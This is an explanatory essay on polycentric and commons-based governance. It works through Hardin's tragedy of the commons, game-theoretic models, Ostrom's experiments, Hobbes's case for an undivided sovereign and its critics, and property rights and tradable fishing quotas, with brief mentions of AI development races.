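# Polycentric and commons-based governance of powerful technologies

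## Why shared resources are overused

In polycentric governance, several formally independent authorities govern a shared problem and take one another into account. In commons-based governance, the users of a resource make and enforce their own rules. Political scientists developed both ideas in the second half of the twentieth century, largely through studies of water supply, policing, fisheries, forests and irrigation. The best known of them, Elinor Ostrom, received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009. An older view held that people who share something valuable will ruin it unless private owners or the state take it over. The dispute has since extended to artificial intelligence, whose developers fear being overtaken if they slow down. The dispute starts from the question of why people overuse what they share, even when they can see the damage coming.

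### Four types of goods

Shared resources are overused partly because of the kind of good they are. Economists sort goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. In 1954, Paul Samuelson distinguished private goods from public goods. In 1965, James Buchanan added club goods, which a group can reserve for its members, and in 1977, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources. The Ostroms also treated both properties as matters of degree.

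| | One user's take leaves less for others | One user's take leaves others about as much |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusion is hard** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: national defence |
| **Exclusion is easy** | Private good: a coat | Toll good: a theatre |

It is hard to keep people out of a fishing ground, just as it is hard to exclude them from national defence, but a fish that one boat catches is no longer available to the others. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, counts lakes, forests, irrigation systems, the stratosphere and the internet among common-pool resources.

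When it is hard to keep people from using a resource, some may free ride, which means enjoying the benefit of other people's efforts without contributing. A fisher who holds back leaves more fish for everyone, including those who do not. Some fishers would gladly cut their catch if the rest did, but will not do it for the benefit of free riders. The same temptation leads people to contribute too little to public goods, and in a fishery it also leads them to take too much.

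*Private and Common Property Rights* (Ostrom, 2000) distinguishes the stock of a common-pool resource (the fish population, the forest) from the flow of units that people withdraw from it (the catch, the timber). Sustainable use requires rules about both. Limiting the number of boats does little if each crew may fish for as long as it likes with any gear.

### Hardin's herders

In the most famous account of overuse, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the American ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) pictured a pasture open to all, where each herder considers adding one more animal. The herder keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. The extra grazing damages the pasture, but all the herders share that damage, so the one who adds the animal bears only a fraction of −1. Because the gain exceeds that share, the herder adds the animal, and every other herder reasons the same way about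 each additional animal. If ten herders split the damage equally, a herder gains from adding an animal as long as the total damage is less than ten times the proceeds.

In a later encyclopedia entry for Econlib, an online economics library, Hardin wrote that even herders who understand the long-run result are generally powerless to prevent it. Each has to survive the short run first, and once a few take more than their share, some of those who had held back give up and join in. His argument depends on scarcity. He allowed that open pastures might work for centuries while war, poaching and disease kept herds small.

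Pollution follows the same logic, except that people put something harmful into a shared resource instead of taking something useful out. A factory owner dumps waste because cleaning it would cost more than the owner's share of the harm from dumping. Fences can help protect a pasture, but not air or flowing water. Hardin concluded that only some form of coercion would stop either overuse or pollution.

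The reasoning was old by 1968. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) found it in Aristotle, who said that people care least for what the most people share, and in the economist William Forster Lloyd, who sketched a theory of it in the 1830s. H. Scott Gordon applied it to fishing in 1954, arguing that fish left in the sea today are worth nothing to a fisherman who has no assurance of finding them there tomorrow.

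### Open access and commons

Hardin's pasture has no rules, so nobody can turn a herder away or limit the size of a herd. This condition is called open access. In Ostrom's work, a commons is a shared resource whose users make and enforce rules for it. Hardin used "commons" for both, and many readers took his argument as proof that sharing itself leads to ruin.

Some English common pastures did limit grazing, through a custom called stinting that allowed each herder to keep only a fixed number of animals on the land. Hardin acknowledged this in his Econlib entry, where he called such pastures "managed commons" and confined his prediction of inevitable ruin to unmanaged ones. That is a large concession, but it leaves open whether users can manage a commons themselves, which was the main question for Ostrom and Hardin's other critics.

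The confusion affects how people read evidence. Hardin's entry opens with satellite pictures of northern Africa from 1974, in which a dark patch of 390 square miles turned out to be a fenced private ranch with plenty of grass. The owners moved their animals among five sections, so that each section rested for four years. Outside the fence, where nomads grazed their herds freely, the ground cover was gone. The pictures are good evidence against open access but provide little evidence about commons, because the comparison did not include a functioning one. In *Common property externalities* (1981), the economist Carlisle Runge instead attributed overgrazing in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, to the breakdown of common property rights that had once regulated grazing.

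Open access can arise in several ways, and Ostrom's essay on property rights gives examples of each. Sometimes no one has successfully claimed the resource, as with the high seas and the atmosphere. Sometimes a government insists on open access. In the early twentieth century, Oregon and Washington stopped local salmon fishermen from limiting entry and setting harvest limits, and in the 1950s the US Department of Justice prosecuted fishing unions under antitrust law for similar attempts. Sometimes the legal owner cannot keep anyone out. From the 1960s on, many developing countries nationalised forests, water and grazing land, which stripped local rules of legal standing, but the governments lacked the money and staff to police these resources. Ostrom cites studies of forests in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India that went from being commons in practice to state property in law, and then to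 open access in practice.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes the herders' problem precise. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Milinski (2026) describes in *Economic Games* as the simplest economic game. It is named after two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

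Ostrom turned Hardin's story into such a game, with two herders, A and B, sharing one meadow. Each can either hold back, grazing half the animals the meadow can feed, or overgraze. In each cell, the first number is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A overgrazes** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A earns 10 by also holding back and 11 by overgrazing. If B overgrazes, A loses 1 by holding back and breaks even by overgrazing. Overgrazing therefore leaves A one unit better off whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both overgraze and earn nothing, though each would have earned 10 if both had held back.

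That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either herder could gain a unit by breaking it. The game is also a social dilemma, in which each party does best by taking more, yet all do worse when all take more.

The problem is different if a herder who overgrazes beside a restrained neighbour earns 9 instead of 11, perhaps because the herder soon suffers from the damage to the meadow.

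| | B holds back | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | −1, 9 |
| **A overgrazes** | 9, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game. Holding back is now the best reply to a neighbour who holds back, and overgrazing is still the best reply to one who overgrazes, so both pairs of matching choices are Nash equilibria. In the standard example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters lose sight of each other while chasing a stag. They can catch the stag together, or either can settle for a hare alone, but a hunter who sticks to the stag while the other goes for a hare gets nothing.

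In the second game, with these payoffs, holding back is the better bet for A if A thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. In the first game, even certainty that B will hold back isn't enough, so the payoffs have to change. A fine of 2 on every overgrazer would be enough, if someone could be relied on to collect it.

Runge argued that grazing on common land is an assurance problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each herder's costs depend on what the others do. Whether this is true of a particular pasture depends on the payoffs there, which theory alone cannot establish. In *Governing the commons*, Ostrom objected more broadly to the presumption that every collective action problem is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the prisoners, people who share a meadow can often meet, bargain and change the rules, and a policy adviser who thinks of them as prisoners will not look for ways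 to help them do so.

### The token game

A game with two herders who have two choices each is very simple. Ostrom and two economists, James Walker and Roy Gardner, wanted a game closer to a real fishery, and they reported experiments with one in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource* (Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues, 2014) sets out the game's numbers.

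Eight people each receive 10 tokens per round, or 25 in a second version. A token in the safe investment always pays 5. The rest go into a shared resource, and if the group puts in X tokens altogether, the resource returns

23X − 0.25X²

in total. The players divide this return in proportion to what each put in. Ostrom compares the choice to splitting a working day between fishing and a factory job at a fixed wage.

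Each token in the shared resource therefore earns 23 − 0.25X. The first few earn far more than the safe return of 5, but each added token lowers the return on every token by 0.25. The total surplus over what the same tokens would have earned safely is 18X − 0.25X², which peaks at 36 tokens.

| | Best joint result | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the shared resource | 36 | 64 |
| Return from the resource | 504 | 448 |
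| What those tokens would earn in safety | 180 | 320 |
| Surplus | 324 | 128 |
| Group's total earnings (10-token version) | 724 | 528 |

At the equilibrium, the group invests 28 more tokens than at the optimum but produces 56 fewer units. It has fished past the point where more effort increases the catch.

To see why the group does not stay at 36 tokens, suppose four players have each put 4 tokens into the resource and the other four have each put in 5. Every token in the resource earns 14. If one of the players with 4 moves a fifth token from the safe option into the resource, the return drops to 13.75 per token for everyone. That player now earns the return on five tokens and gains 7.75, after subtracting the 5 that the token would have earned in the safe option. The other seven players have 32 tokens in the resource and lose 8 between them. The move leaves the group slightly worse off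 and the player much better off, which is the calculation Hardin described.

Once everyone has put in 8 tokens, no player can earn more by changing only their own amount. Each player earns 66, with 56 from the shared resource and 10 from the two tokens kept safe. A player who put in a ninth token or took one back would earn 65.75.

The token game differs slightly from both of the herders' games. A player's best investment is 36 minus half of what the others put in, up to the limit of the player's tokens, so a player should invest less when others invest more. With *n* players and enough tokens, the equilibrium total is 72 × *n*/(*n* + 1). A single owner would invest 36, which gives the best joint result, while two users would invest 48 in total. As the number of users grows without limit, the total approaches 72, where a token in the shared resource earns only what it would in the safe investment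 and the whole benefit of having the resource is lost.

Real players who could not communicate did about this badly, or worse. Ostrom reports that groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned an average of 37 percent of the maximum surplus, compared with about 40 percent at the equilibrium. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each earned −3 percent, so they would have done slightly better to leave the resource alone. The theory does not explain this difference, because having more tokens does not change what the next token earns.

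Players also did not settle at 8 tokens each. EconPort's *Investment Game* describes a rerun in which total investment rose and fell in pulses, and many players invested more whenever the shared resource had just paid better than the safe one. Researchers at the University of Puget Sound ran the game with 64 students for *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games* (2026). Group totals moved toward 64 tokens over the rounds but did not match it. When half of each group had 25 tokens and half had 10, the richer players invested more than 8 on average and the poorer ones less, though the standard model predicts no difference between them. The poorer players' payoffs fell by 13 percent, while the richer players' hardly fell.

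The game leaves out the risk that players will destroy the resource, because the resource renews itself fully every round. The basic version also leaves out anything that might restrain players, including conversation and fines, which the same researchers added in other sessions.

### Market, hierarchy and polycentric governance

Outside the laboratory, people have several ways to restrain one another. One is market governance, which works through private rights, prices, contracts and liability for harm. In a fishery, it might give each boat owner a tradable share of the catch, so anyone who wants to catch more has to pay someone else to catch less.

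In hierarchical governance, one authority above the users imposes and enforces the rules. For example, a national agency might set the fishing season and catch limit for an entire coast and send its own inspectors to the docks.

Polycentric governance spreads these tasks among several formally independent authorities that take one another into account. Each harbour might make rules for its own waters and watch its own boats, while a regional council settles disputes between harbours and a national agency surveys the fish stock.

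## Hobbes's case for a single enforcer

The most thorough defence of hierarchical governance is *Leviathan*, which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published in 1651, after nearly a decade of civil war. Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them live in a state of war, that agreements alone cannot end it, and that whoever does end it must hold undivided power. In the 1970s, environmental writers applied his conclusion to shared resources. A reader can accept that rules need force behind them and still doubt that one person or body must hold all of that force.

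### Equality and fear

In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind*, the thirteenth chapter, Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but not by enough to be safe, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Equal ability also gives people equal hope of getting what they want, and two people who want the same thing become enemies if they cannot both have it. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to band together and take it, and the new owners then face the same danger.

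The next premise is fear, which Hobbes called "diffidence", meaning distrust. He thought the most reasonable protection was to strike first and keep mastering other people until nobody left was strong enough to be a threat. This applies even to people who would be content with what they have, because some others enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, and a purely defensive person would not last long against them.

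Hobbes gave three causes of quarrel: gain, fear and glory. Glory makes people fight over a word, a smile or any other sign of contempt. He used "war" to mean a lasting readiness to fight, and compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. He described life in that condition as "solitary, poore, nasty, brutish, and short". People have little reason to farm, build or trade, because they cannot count on keeping the results.

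Hobbes pointed out that people lock their doors and chests even where there are laws and armed officers, which shows what they think of their neighbours. He also cited the peoples of America, who he said had no government beyond small families, and life during civil wars. The American example is poor, because many peoples there had chiefs, councils and confederacies. Civil war is better evidence, though it shows what happens when a state breaks apart into armed factions, which may differ from life where there has never been a state.

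Only one of Hobbes's causes of quarrel fits the prisoner's dilemma well, though modern readers often treat his whole state of nature as one. A person who attacks for gain does better by attacking, whatever the other person does. A person who attacks from fear would rather live in peace beside a peaceful neighbour, as in the assurance game. With the payoffs given earlier, holding back is better only if the neighbour is at least 50% likely to hold back too. Suppose one person in five enjoys conquest, and fear has already led two in five of the others to strike first. Then only 48% of people are holding back, so the remaining peaceful people should strike as well. A minority of aggressors can therefore start a war that most people did not want.

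The herders' problem can also be read as either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, though *Digging deeper into Hardin's pasture* notes that even an assurance game may end like a prisoner's dilemma, depending on trust and communication. An enforcer has an easier job in an assurance game, where it mainly has to convince people that their neighbours will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to outweigh the temptation to take more, which remains even when everyone else holds back.

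### Agreements without force

People in this condition could try to make peace by covenant, Hobbes's term for an agreement that at least one party is to perform later. Whoever performs first risks getting nothing in return. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter, Hobbes says that covenants of mutual trust are invalid when either side fears that the other will not perform, and this fear never goes away without a common power. Everyone also keeps the right of nature, which *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts* defines as the liberty to do whatever one judges best for preserving one's own life.

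Hobbes's solution is a power that can compel all parties equally to keep their covenant, by threatening a punishment greater than the benefit they expect from breaking it. Economists still use the same condition, that a penalty deters if it exceeds the gain from cheating.

Hobbes thought anyone could work out good rules by reason. He called these rules "laws of nature", and they include one on shared resources. People should use in common what they cannot divide, without limit if there is enough for everyone and otherwise in proportion to the number of people with a right to it. If they can neither divide nor share something, they should draw lots for it or take turns. They should also submit disputes to an arbitrator, because nobody is a fit judge in their own case.

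Hobbes argues in the seventeenth chapter, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, that such laws go against pride, partiality and the desire for revenge, so people keep them only when it is safe to do so. He wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words", and Ostrom, Walker and Gardner later took the title of their paper on experiments with promises and penalties from that sentence.

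Hobbes also did not think that people could make themselves safe by banding together without a ruler. He argued that a small alliance invites attack because a few extra fighters are enough to give the other side the advantage. In a large crowd, people who each follow their own judgement get in one another's way. An alliance against a shared enemy may hold for one war, but its members fall out once the enemy is gone. To the objection that bees and ants live together peacefully without a ruler, Hobbes replied that the private good and the common good are the same among bees, while people measure what they have against what others have.

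### The Foole

The "Foole" in the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* says there is no such thing as justice. *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* (Springborg, 2010) traces this line to a Psalm about a fool who denies God. Hobbes's Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them, but he asks why it would be unreasonable to break one when doing so is to his advantage, particularly if it would make him strong enough to ignore everyone else's power.

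Hobbes replies that we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee, and that a lucky result does not make a reckless choice reasonable. He adds that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and a person who breaks covenants and thinks it reasonable to do so can join or stay in an alliance only if the other members make a mistake. Since no one can count on other people's mistakes, breaking covenants is a bad policy.

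The herders example shows when this works. Suppose two herders who hold back earn 10 each per season. One of them can earn 11 in a single season by cheating, but if the neighbour finds out, both will overgraze from then on and earn nothing. If there is always a 50% chance of another season, the expected value of all future seasons is 10. Cheating gains 1 now and risks losing 10, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in ten.

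Hobbes's reply to the Foole is weaker when breaches are hard to detect or the parties do not expect to meet again. It is weakest against the Foole's own example, in which someone breaks faith to win a kingdom and no longer needs allies. Hobbes answers that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that success would teach others to rebel in turn. But both points depend on the odds, which vary. Henry VII, for example, took the English throne in battle in 1485 and kept it until he died.

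The reply also creates a problem for Hobbes's larger argument, because if fear of losing allies keeps people honest, some covenants should work without a sovereign. Hobbes limits his answer to cases in which the other party has already performed or some power can compel performance, but a person has less to fear from going first if they know the second party has good reason to perform. Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, reads Hobbes as saying that cooperation without a state is possible but precarious, because people have no assurance that others are reliable. On that reading, the case for a sovereign is strongest among large numbers of strangers and much weaker in a village where people deal with each other repeatedly.

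### Undivided power

In Hobbes's solution, each person covenants with every other to give up the right of self-government to one person or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. That person or assembly becomes the sovereign, with final and undivided power to make and enforce rules. A majority chooses the sovereign, and those who voted against the choice must accept it.

In "Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution", chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that the sovereign makes no covenant with the subjects and so cannot break one, and that subjects may not depose or punish a ruler whose acts they have authorised. He also argues on practical grounds that if some subjects said the sovereign had broken a promise and the sovereign denied it, nobody could judge between them and they would have to settle it by fighting.

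Hobbes thought the main powers of government were useless if separated, because courts need soldiers to carry out their judgements and soldiers need money. He blamed the English civil war on the opinion that these powers were divided between the King, the Lords and the Commons. The sovereign could still hand lesser powers to others, such as the right to coin money, so Hobbes wanted to centralise final authority but not every task of government.

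In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes adds an argument from regress. If the law bound the sovereign, someone would have to be able to judge and punish the sovereign, and that person would be the real sovereign. If the law bound that person too, there would have to be a third above the second, and so on without end. Hobbes also rejects dividing power among several bodies, which is central to polycentric governance. If an assembly controls taxes, one man commands the army, and laws need the consent of both and of a third party, he says the result is three factions instead of one state. He warns against having many corporations, which he calls lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, "like wormes in the entrayles of a naturall man".

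### Relations between states

States have no common power over them either. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that kings stand like gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another, and he calls this a posture of war. But he does not propose a sovereign over the kings, because by arming themselves they protect their subjects' work, such as farming, and so spare them the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

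Many scholars of international relations have extended Hobbes's argument from persons to states and inferred that only a world sovereign could stop wars. Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), argues that this misreads Hobbes, who expected a state that could secure peace at home to be unlikely to start aggressive wars abroad. On his reading, better states were the remedy for both civil and international conflict. Chapter 29 of *Leviathan* partly supports him, because Hobbes lists the "insatiable appetite" for more territory among the diseases of a state. In chapter 17, however, Hobbes says that cities and kingdoms enlarge their dominions for their own security, on any pretence of danger, which makes them sound much more like the individuals who strike first in the state of nature.

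Sætra accepts that Hobbes did not argue for world government but thinks Hobbes's premises lead to it. Hobbes judged governments by what they do for individuals, so if states cannot protect individuals from war or climate change, a political unit larger than the state may be better. Sætra's examples are Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the failure of states to cut emissions fast enough.

Hobbes's reason for stopping at the state, and not arguing for a world government, depends on how much damage states can do to one another. Frontier forts and garrisons could protect a harvest from seventeenth-century guns but not from nuclear missiles. Grewal notes that Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of the view that states struggle for power in a world without a ruler, came to support a global state because of the danger of nuclear war. Proposals for a world authority over AI follow similar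 reasoning.

### Leviathan and the commons

The coercion Hardin proposed against pollution in 1968 was fairly mild. He called for "coercive laws or taxing devices" that would make it cheaper for polluters to treat their waste than to dump it. His slogan, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", allows for a democratic vote.

Other writers went further. The American political scientist William Ophuls argued in a 1973 essay, "Leviathan or Oblivion?", that cooperation could not solve environmental problems and that only "the tragic necessity of Leviathan" would let people escape the tragedy of the commons. The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote in 1974 that "iron governments", perhaps military ones, would be needed to control ecological problems. By 1978, Hardin was calling for people to be subject to "a coercive force outside their individual psyches", which he named Leviathan, after Hobbes.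 Elinor Ostrom quoted these passages in *Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), and observed that many governments, particularly in poorer countries, had followed such advice.

Hobbes's argument leaves a gap when applied to shared resources, because he wanted a sovereign who could stop people from killing and robbing one another, and people can overfish peacefully under such a sovereign. Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England, was within reach of one of the strongest governments in the world. Yet by 1989, Ostrom reports, catches of cod, flounder and haddock were only a quarter of their 1960s level. Congress had passed laws, but officials enforced them erratically. Some members wanted more legislation, while spokesmen for the fishers said the grounds would have been in better shape without the government's sporadic attempts to regulate them.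 Neither side had shown what a consistently enforced rule would have done. But the example does show that having a sovereign is not enough, and that someone must also find out who is overfishing and enforce a penalty.

### A fine with errors

Ostrom examined that problem by adding an enforcement agency to the two-herder prisoner's dilemma. The agency knows how many animals the meadow can feed, and it fines overgrazers 2 units. The table's middle column shows what herder A earns if the agency fines every overgrazer and no one else. The last column shows what A earns if it fines 70% of overgrazers and 30% of herders who did not overgraze.

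| | No agency | Perfect detection | 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| **A overgrazes, B holds back** | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| **A holds back, B overgrazes** | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| **Both overgraze** | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |

With perfect detection, each herder does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so each earns 10. With the less accurate agency, each does better by overgrazing, earning 9.6 rather than 9.4 if the other holds back and −1.4 rather than −1.6 if the other overgrazes. Both therefore overgraze and earn −1.4 each, which is worse than the 0 they would have earned without the agency.

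The general condition takes only a few steps. Let *F* be the fine, *y* the share of overgrazers who receive it, and *x* the share of restrained herders who receive it by mistake. Beside a neighbour who holds back, A can expect to earn

10 − *xF* by holding back, and

11 − *yF* by overgrazing.

Holding back pays better if 10 − *xF* is greater than 11 − *yF*. Rearranging gives

*F* × (*y* − *x*) > 1.

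If the neighbour overgrazes, A gets −1 − *xF* by cooperating and −*yF* by overgrazing, so cooperating is better for A under the same condition, (*y* − *x*)*F* > 1. The 1 is what a herder gains by cheating. The fine, multiplied by the difference between the probabilities of correct and mistaken punishment, must therefore exceed that gain. Hobbes's condition, that the punishment must exceed the benefit of the breach, is the special case in which the agency makes no mistakes.

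In the example, the gap of 0.4 times the fine of 2 is 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1. As Ostrom found, an agency that is equally accurate with both groups must be right more than 75% of the time. Mistaken fines matter as much as missed ones, because a herder who risks a fine either way has less reason to hold back. An agency that never fines an innocent herder deters overgrazing even if it catches only 60% of overgrazers, since 2 × 0.6 is 1.2. Catching every overgrazer is not enough if the agency also fines 55% of innocent herders, since 2 × 0.45 is 0.9.

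A larger fine can make up for poor information, but it also costs innocent herders more. At 70% accuracy, any fine above 2.5 deters overgrazing. With a fine of 3, holding back earns 9.1 and overgrazing earns 8.9, but herders who hold back lose an average of 0.9 each to mistaken fines. At 52% accuracy, the fine would have to exceed 25, and herders who hold back would lose more on average than the 10 units they get from the meadow. If the agency keeps the money and its accuracy is below about 52.4%, any fine large enough to deter overgrazing leaves the herders worse off than having no agency.

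Errors do less harm in an assurance game. If a herder's neighbour holds back, overgrazing earns 9 before any fine and 7.6 after the expected fine from the 70% agency, while holding back earns 9.4. Herders who already trust each other will therefore keep holding back despite the agency's mistakes. But the agency could not get herders who expect each other to overgraze to hold back, because holding back would earn −1.6 and overgrazing −1.4.

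Ostrom chose the 70% figure as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often real agencies err. She believed such errors were more common than policy writers assumed, because distant officials seldom know enough about a particular place and time. Error rates also depend heavily on what the rule covers, since an inspector can count boats in a harbour far more reliably than fish thrown overboard at sea. The model also leaves out the cost of running the agency and the risk that the agency misjudges how many animals the meadow can feed. If it sets the limit too high, herders will ruin the grass even if they all obey.

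Inspectors also have interests of their own. Ostrom writes that some countries that nationalised village forests issued elaborate regulations but paid their foresters so little that they commonly took bribes to supplement their income. In the herders' game, if an inspector accepts a bribe of 0.5 instead of imposing a fine of 2, overgrazing becomes profitable again, even if the inspector discovers every case.

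### An enforcer whom the herders hire

Ostrom also described a game in which the herders write the rule themselves and pay someone to enforce it. Before grazing begins, they negotiate how to divide the meadow and the cost of enforcement, and nothing takes effect unless both agree. They settle on an equal division, and each earns 10 minus a share of the cost. Either herder can refuse if the enforcer charges too much or the other herder proposes a limit based on bad information, and both then go back to earning 0. They could not refuse the 70% agency, and each earned −1.4 under it.

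Herders who use the same meadow every year also have better information than a distant official. They know roughly how much grass there is, they see one another's animals, and each has a reason to report a neighbour who breaks the contract. Ostrom compares the arrangement to private arbitration between businesses and to sports leagues, which employ their own referees. She also warns that analysts who see no government agency may assume nobody enforces any rules and mistake a working agreement for open access.

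Hobbes would ask what makes the enforcer keep a promise to enforce. The game assumes that the enforcer never fails, and Ostrom concedes that a real one might. She also stresses that groups like this need reliable courts to enforce their contracts, and a state usually provides those courts. Her game is therefore a better argument against having a sovereign write the rules for each meadow than against having a sovereign at all.

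### Who restrains the sovereign

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke objected that people who fear one another would be foolish to seek safety under an absolute ruler. He compared this to taking care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes but being content to be devoured by lions. Hobbes's own rule that nobody should judge their own case also counts against him, since his sovereign judges every dispute it has with a subject.

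Hobbes anticipates this objection in the eighteenth chapter. He replies that a ruler's strength lies in the vigour of the subjects, so a ruler gains nothing by weakening them, and that even the worst government does hardly any harm compared with a civil war. The first claim describes an incentive, which a ruler may ignore or misunderstand, and later history contradicts the second. Between 1959 and 1961, a famine that followed the Chinese government's farm policies killed tens of millions of people in peacetime, while local officials reported harvests that did not exist. No independent body could correct the figures or stop the policies. The government had undivided power but lacked the accurate information that Ostrom's enforcement game depends on.

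Hobbes's regress argument is harder to answer. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom, Elinor Ostrom's husband and collaborator, tried to answer it in *The Political Theory of a Compound Republic* (1971), a study of the ideas behind the American constitution. He argued that if one authority makes the law and stands above it, the law cannot protect anyone from that authority. The American constitution gives several bodies limited powers and lets each check the others. The legislature controls the money, the president commands the army, courts can rule against both, and voters can replace many of the officials. *Polycentricity* (1972) describes such a system as one in which nobody holds an ultimate monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Hobbes's regress assumes that every judge needs a higher judge, so it does not arise if the authorities check one another.

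A defender of Hobbes can ask who decides when the authorities disagree and none gives way. In the United States, such a disagreement led in 1861 to a civil war over slavery and over whether states could leave the union, and more than 600,000 people died. But the country has divided power in this way since 1789 and has had one such war, so Hobbes's claim that divided powers destroy each other is too strong as a general law. The American case supports a narrower warning that divided authority needs some accepted way to settle disputes over who may decide what.

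### Order without central force

Vincent Ostrom divided the power to punish among several public authorities. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, asked whether there could be legal order if ordinary people did all the punishing. In their model, published in *What Is Law?* (2012), a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and may cheat either of them. The threat of a boycott deters the seller only if both buyers would join it, because losing one buyer costs too little. But the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating, so each risks starting a boycott that the other does not join.

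An institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable can solve this problem without police. Once both buyers know its ruling, and each expects the other to act on it, they can boycott together. Because the institution cannot force anyone to take part, its rulings must serve both buyers well enough to keep them involved. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why legal rules tend to be public, clear, stable and general. Hobbes gave both judgement and force to the sovereign, but their model centralises only judgement and leaves force with the people who have a stake in the outcome.

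The arrangement works only if people can punish an offender without losing too much themselves, and if the offender needs those people. A seller who can find new customers elsewhere has little to fear from a boycott, as does someone strong enough to take goods without paying. In the Foole's example, too, the prize is large enough that the winner no longer needs anyone else.

Medieval Iceland was close to a test of Hobbes's argument. From about 930, it had courts and a yearly assembly at which an official recited the law, but it had no king or police. A person who won a case had to enforce the judgement with the help of relatives and allies. The system lasted for more than three centuries. In its last decades, a few families gained control of most of the chieftaincies and fought one another for supremacy, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the king of Norway.

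## Property rights, prices and liability

Market governance relies on the same self-interest that ruins Hardin's pasture. If one person owns the whole pasture, the owner bears all of the damage from an extra animal, and so has a reason to stop adding animals once the damage exceeds the proceeds. Buyers will pay more for a pasture with good grass, so even an owner who plans to sell next year has a reason to look after it.

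A market still needs the state to perform some of the functions Hobbes gave the sovereign. Courts or legislatures define the property right, and the owner usually watches for trespassers. The state has to back the owner's claim against them, but it doesn't have to know how many animals the meadow can feed.

### Dividing the resource

Lobster fishers in Ascension Bay, in Mexico, have divided the bay into plots of between half a square kilometre and more than three. Each member of their cooperative controls particular plots, and members sell or barter several of them every season. Schlager and Ostrom, in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992), used the bay as an example of full ownership, which they broke down into five rights:

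- Access is the right to enter the resource.
- Withdrawal is the right to take something from it, such as fish or water.
- Management is the right to regulate how people use the resource and to improve it.
- Exclusion is the right to decide who has access and how they may transfer it.
- Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

People can hold some of these rights without the others. In fisheries, they often hold them in four combinations.

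| Position | Rights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised user | Access and withdrawal | Alaskan salmon and herring fishers with permits |
| Claimant | The same, plus management | Net fishers at Jambudwip, India, who have rules about where crews set their nets but do not decide who may fish |
| Proprietor | The same, plus exclusion | Newfoundland cod fishers, who assign fishing spots through a lottery open only to locals |
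| Owner | All five | Lobster fishers in Ascension Bay |

Alaskan fishers can sell their permits, but a state commission sets the number of permits, and the fishers have no direct part in making the rules. A market in permits can therefore leave all the rule-making with the state.

Economists value the right to sell a resource (alienation) because a sale can move it to whoever will make the most of it. But Schlager and Ostrom found that proprietors, who cannot sell, often have enough reason to invest for the long term. In Turkey, members of a fishing cooperative lease a lagoon from the government and cannot sell their rights, yet they patrol its boundary and caught three outside boats in 1983. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) reviewed the evidence from the 22 years after Hardin's article and concluded that private, state and communal property could all work.

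Dividing a resource among owners works badly when the resource moves. A plot of sea is worth little to someone who fishes for tuna, because the fish that one owner spares will soon swim into another owner's plot. A meadow poses a similar problem if rain falls on a different part of it each year. Elinor Ostrom pointed out in *Governing the Commons* that two herders who split such a meadow may each have too little grass in some years and more than they need in others, while herders who share it can follow the rain. Splitting the meadow also requires a fence, which may cost more than the grass is worth.

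### Tradable catch quotas

Where fish move around, a government can divide the catch instead of the water. It limits the total catch and gives each boat owner a share, or quota, which the owner can sell. Suppose a tonne of fish sells for 10, and catching it costs one owner 4 and another 7. The first owner would earn 6 from a tonne of quota and the second would earn 3, so both gain if the second sells that quota to the first for between 3 and 6. The trade lowers the cost of landing the fish without changing the total catch.

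Individual quotas also remove a reason to hurry. Under a single limit for the whole fleet, each crew tries to catch as much as possible before the others use up the limit. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith compared 39 US fisheries that divided their catch with similar fisheries that did not, before and after the change. They found that dividing the catch lengthened fishing seasons.

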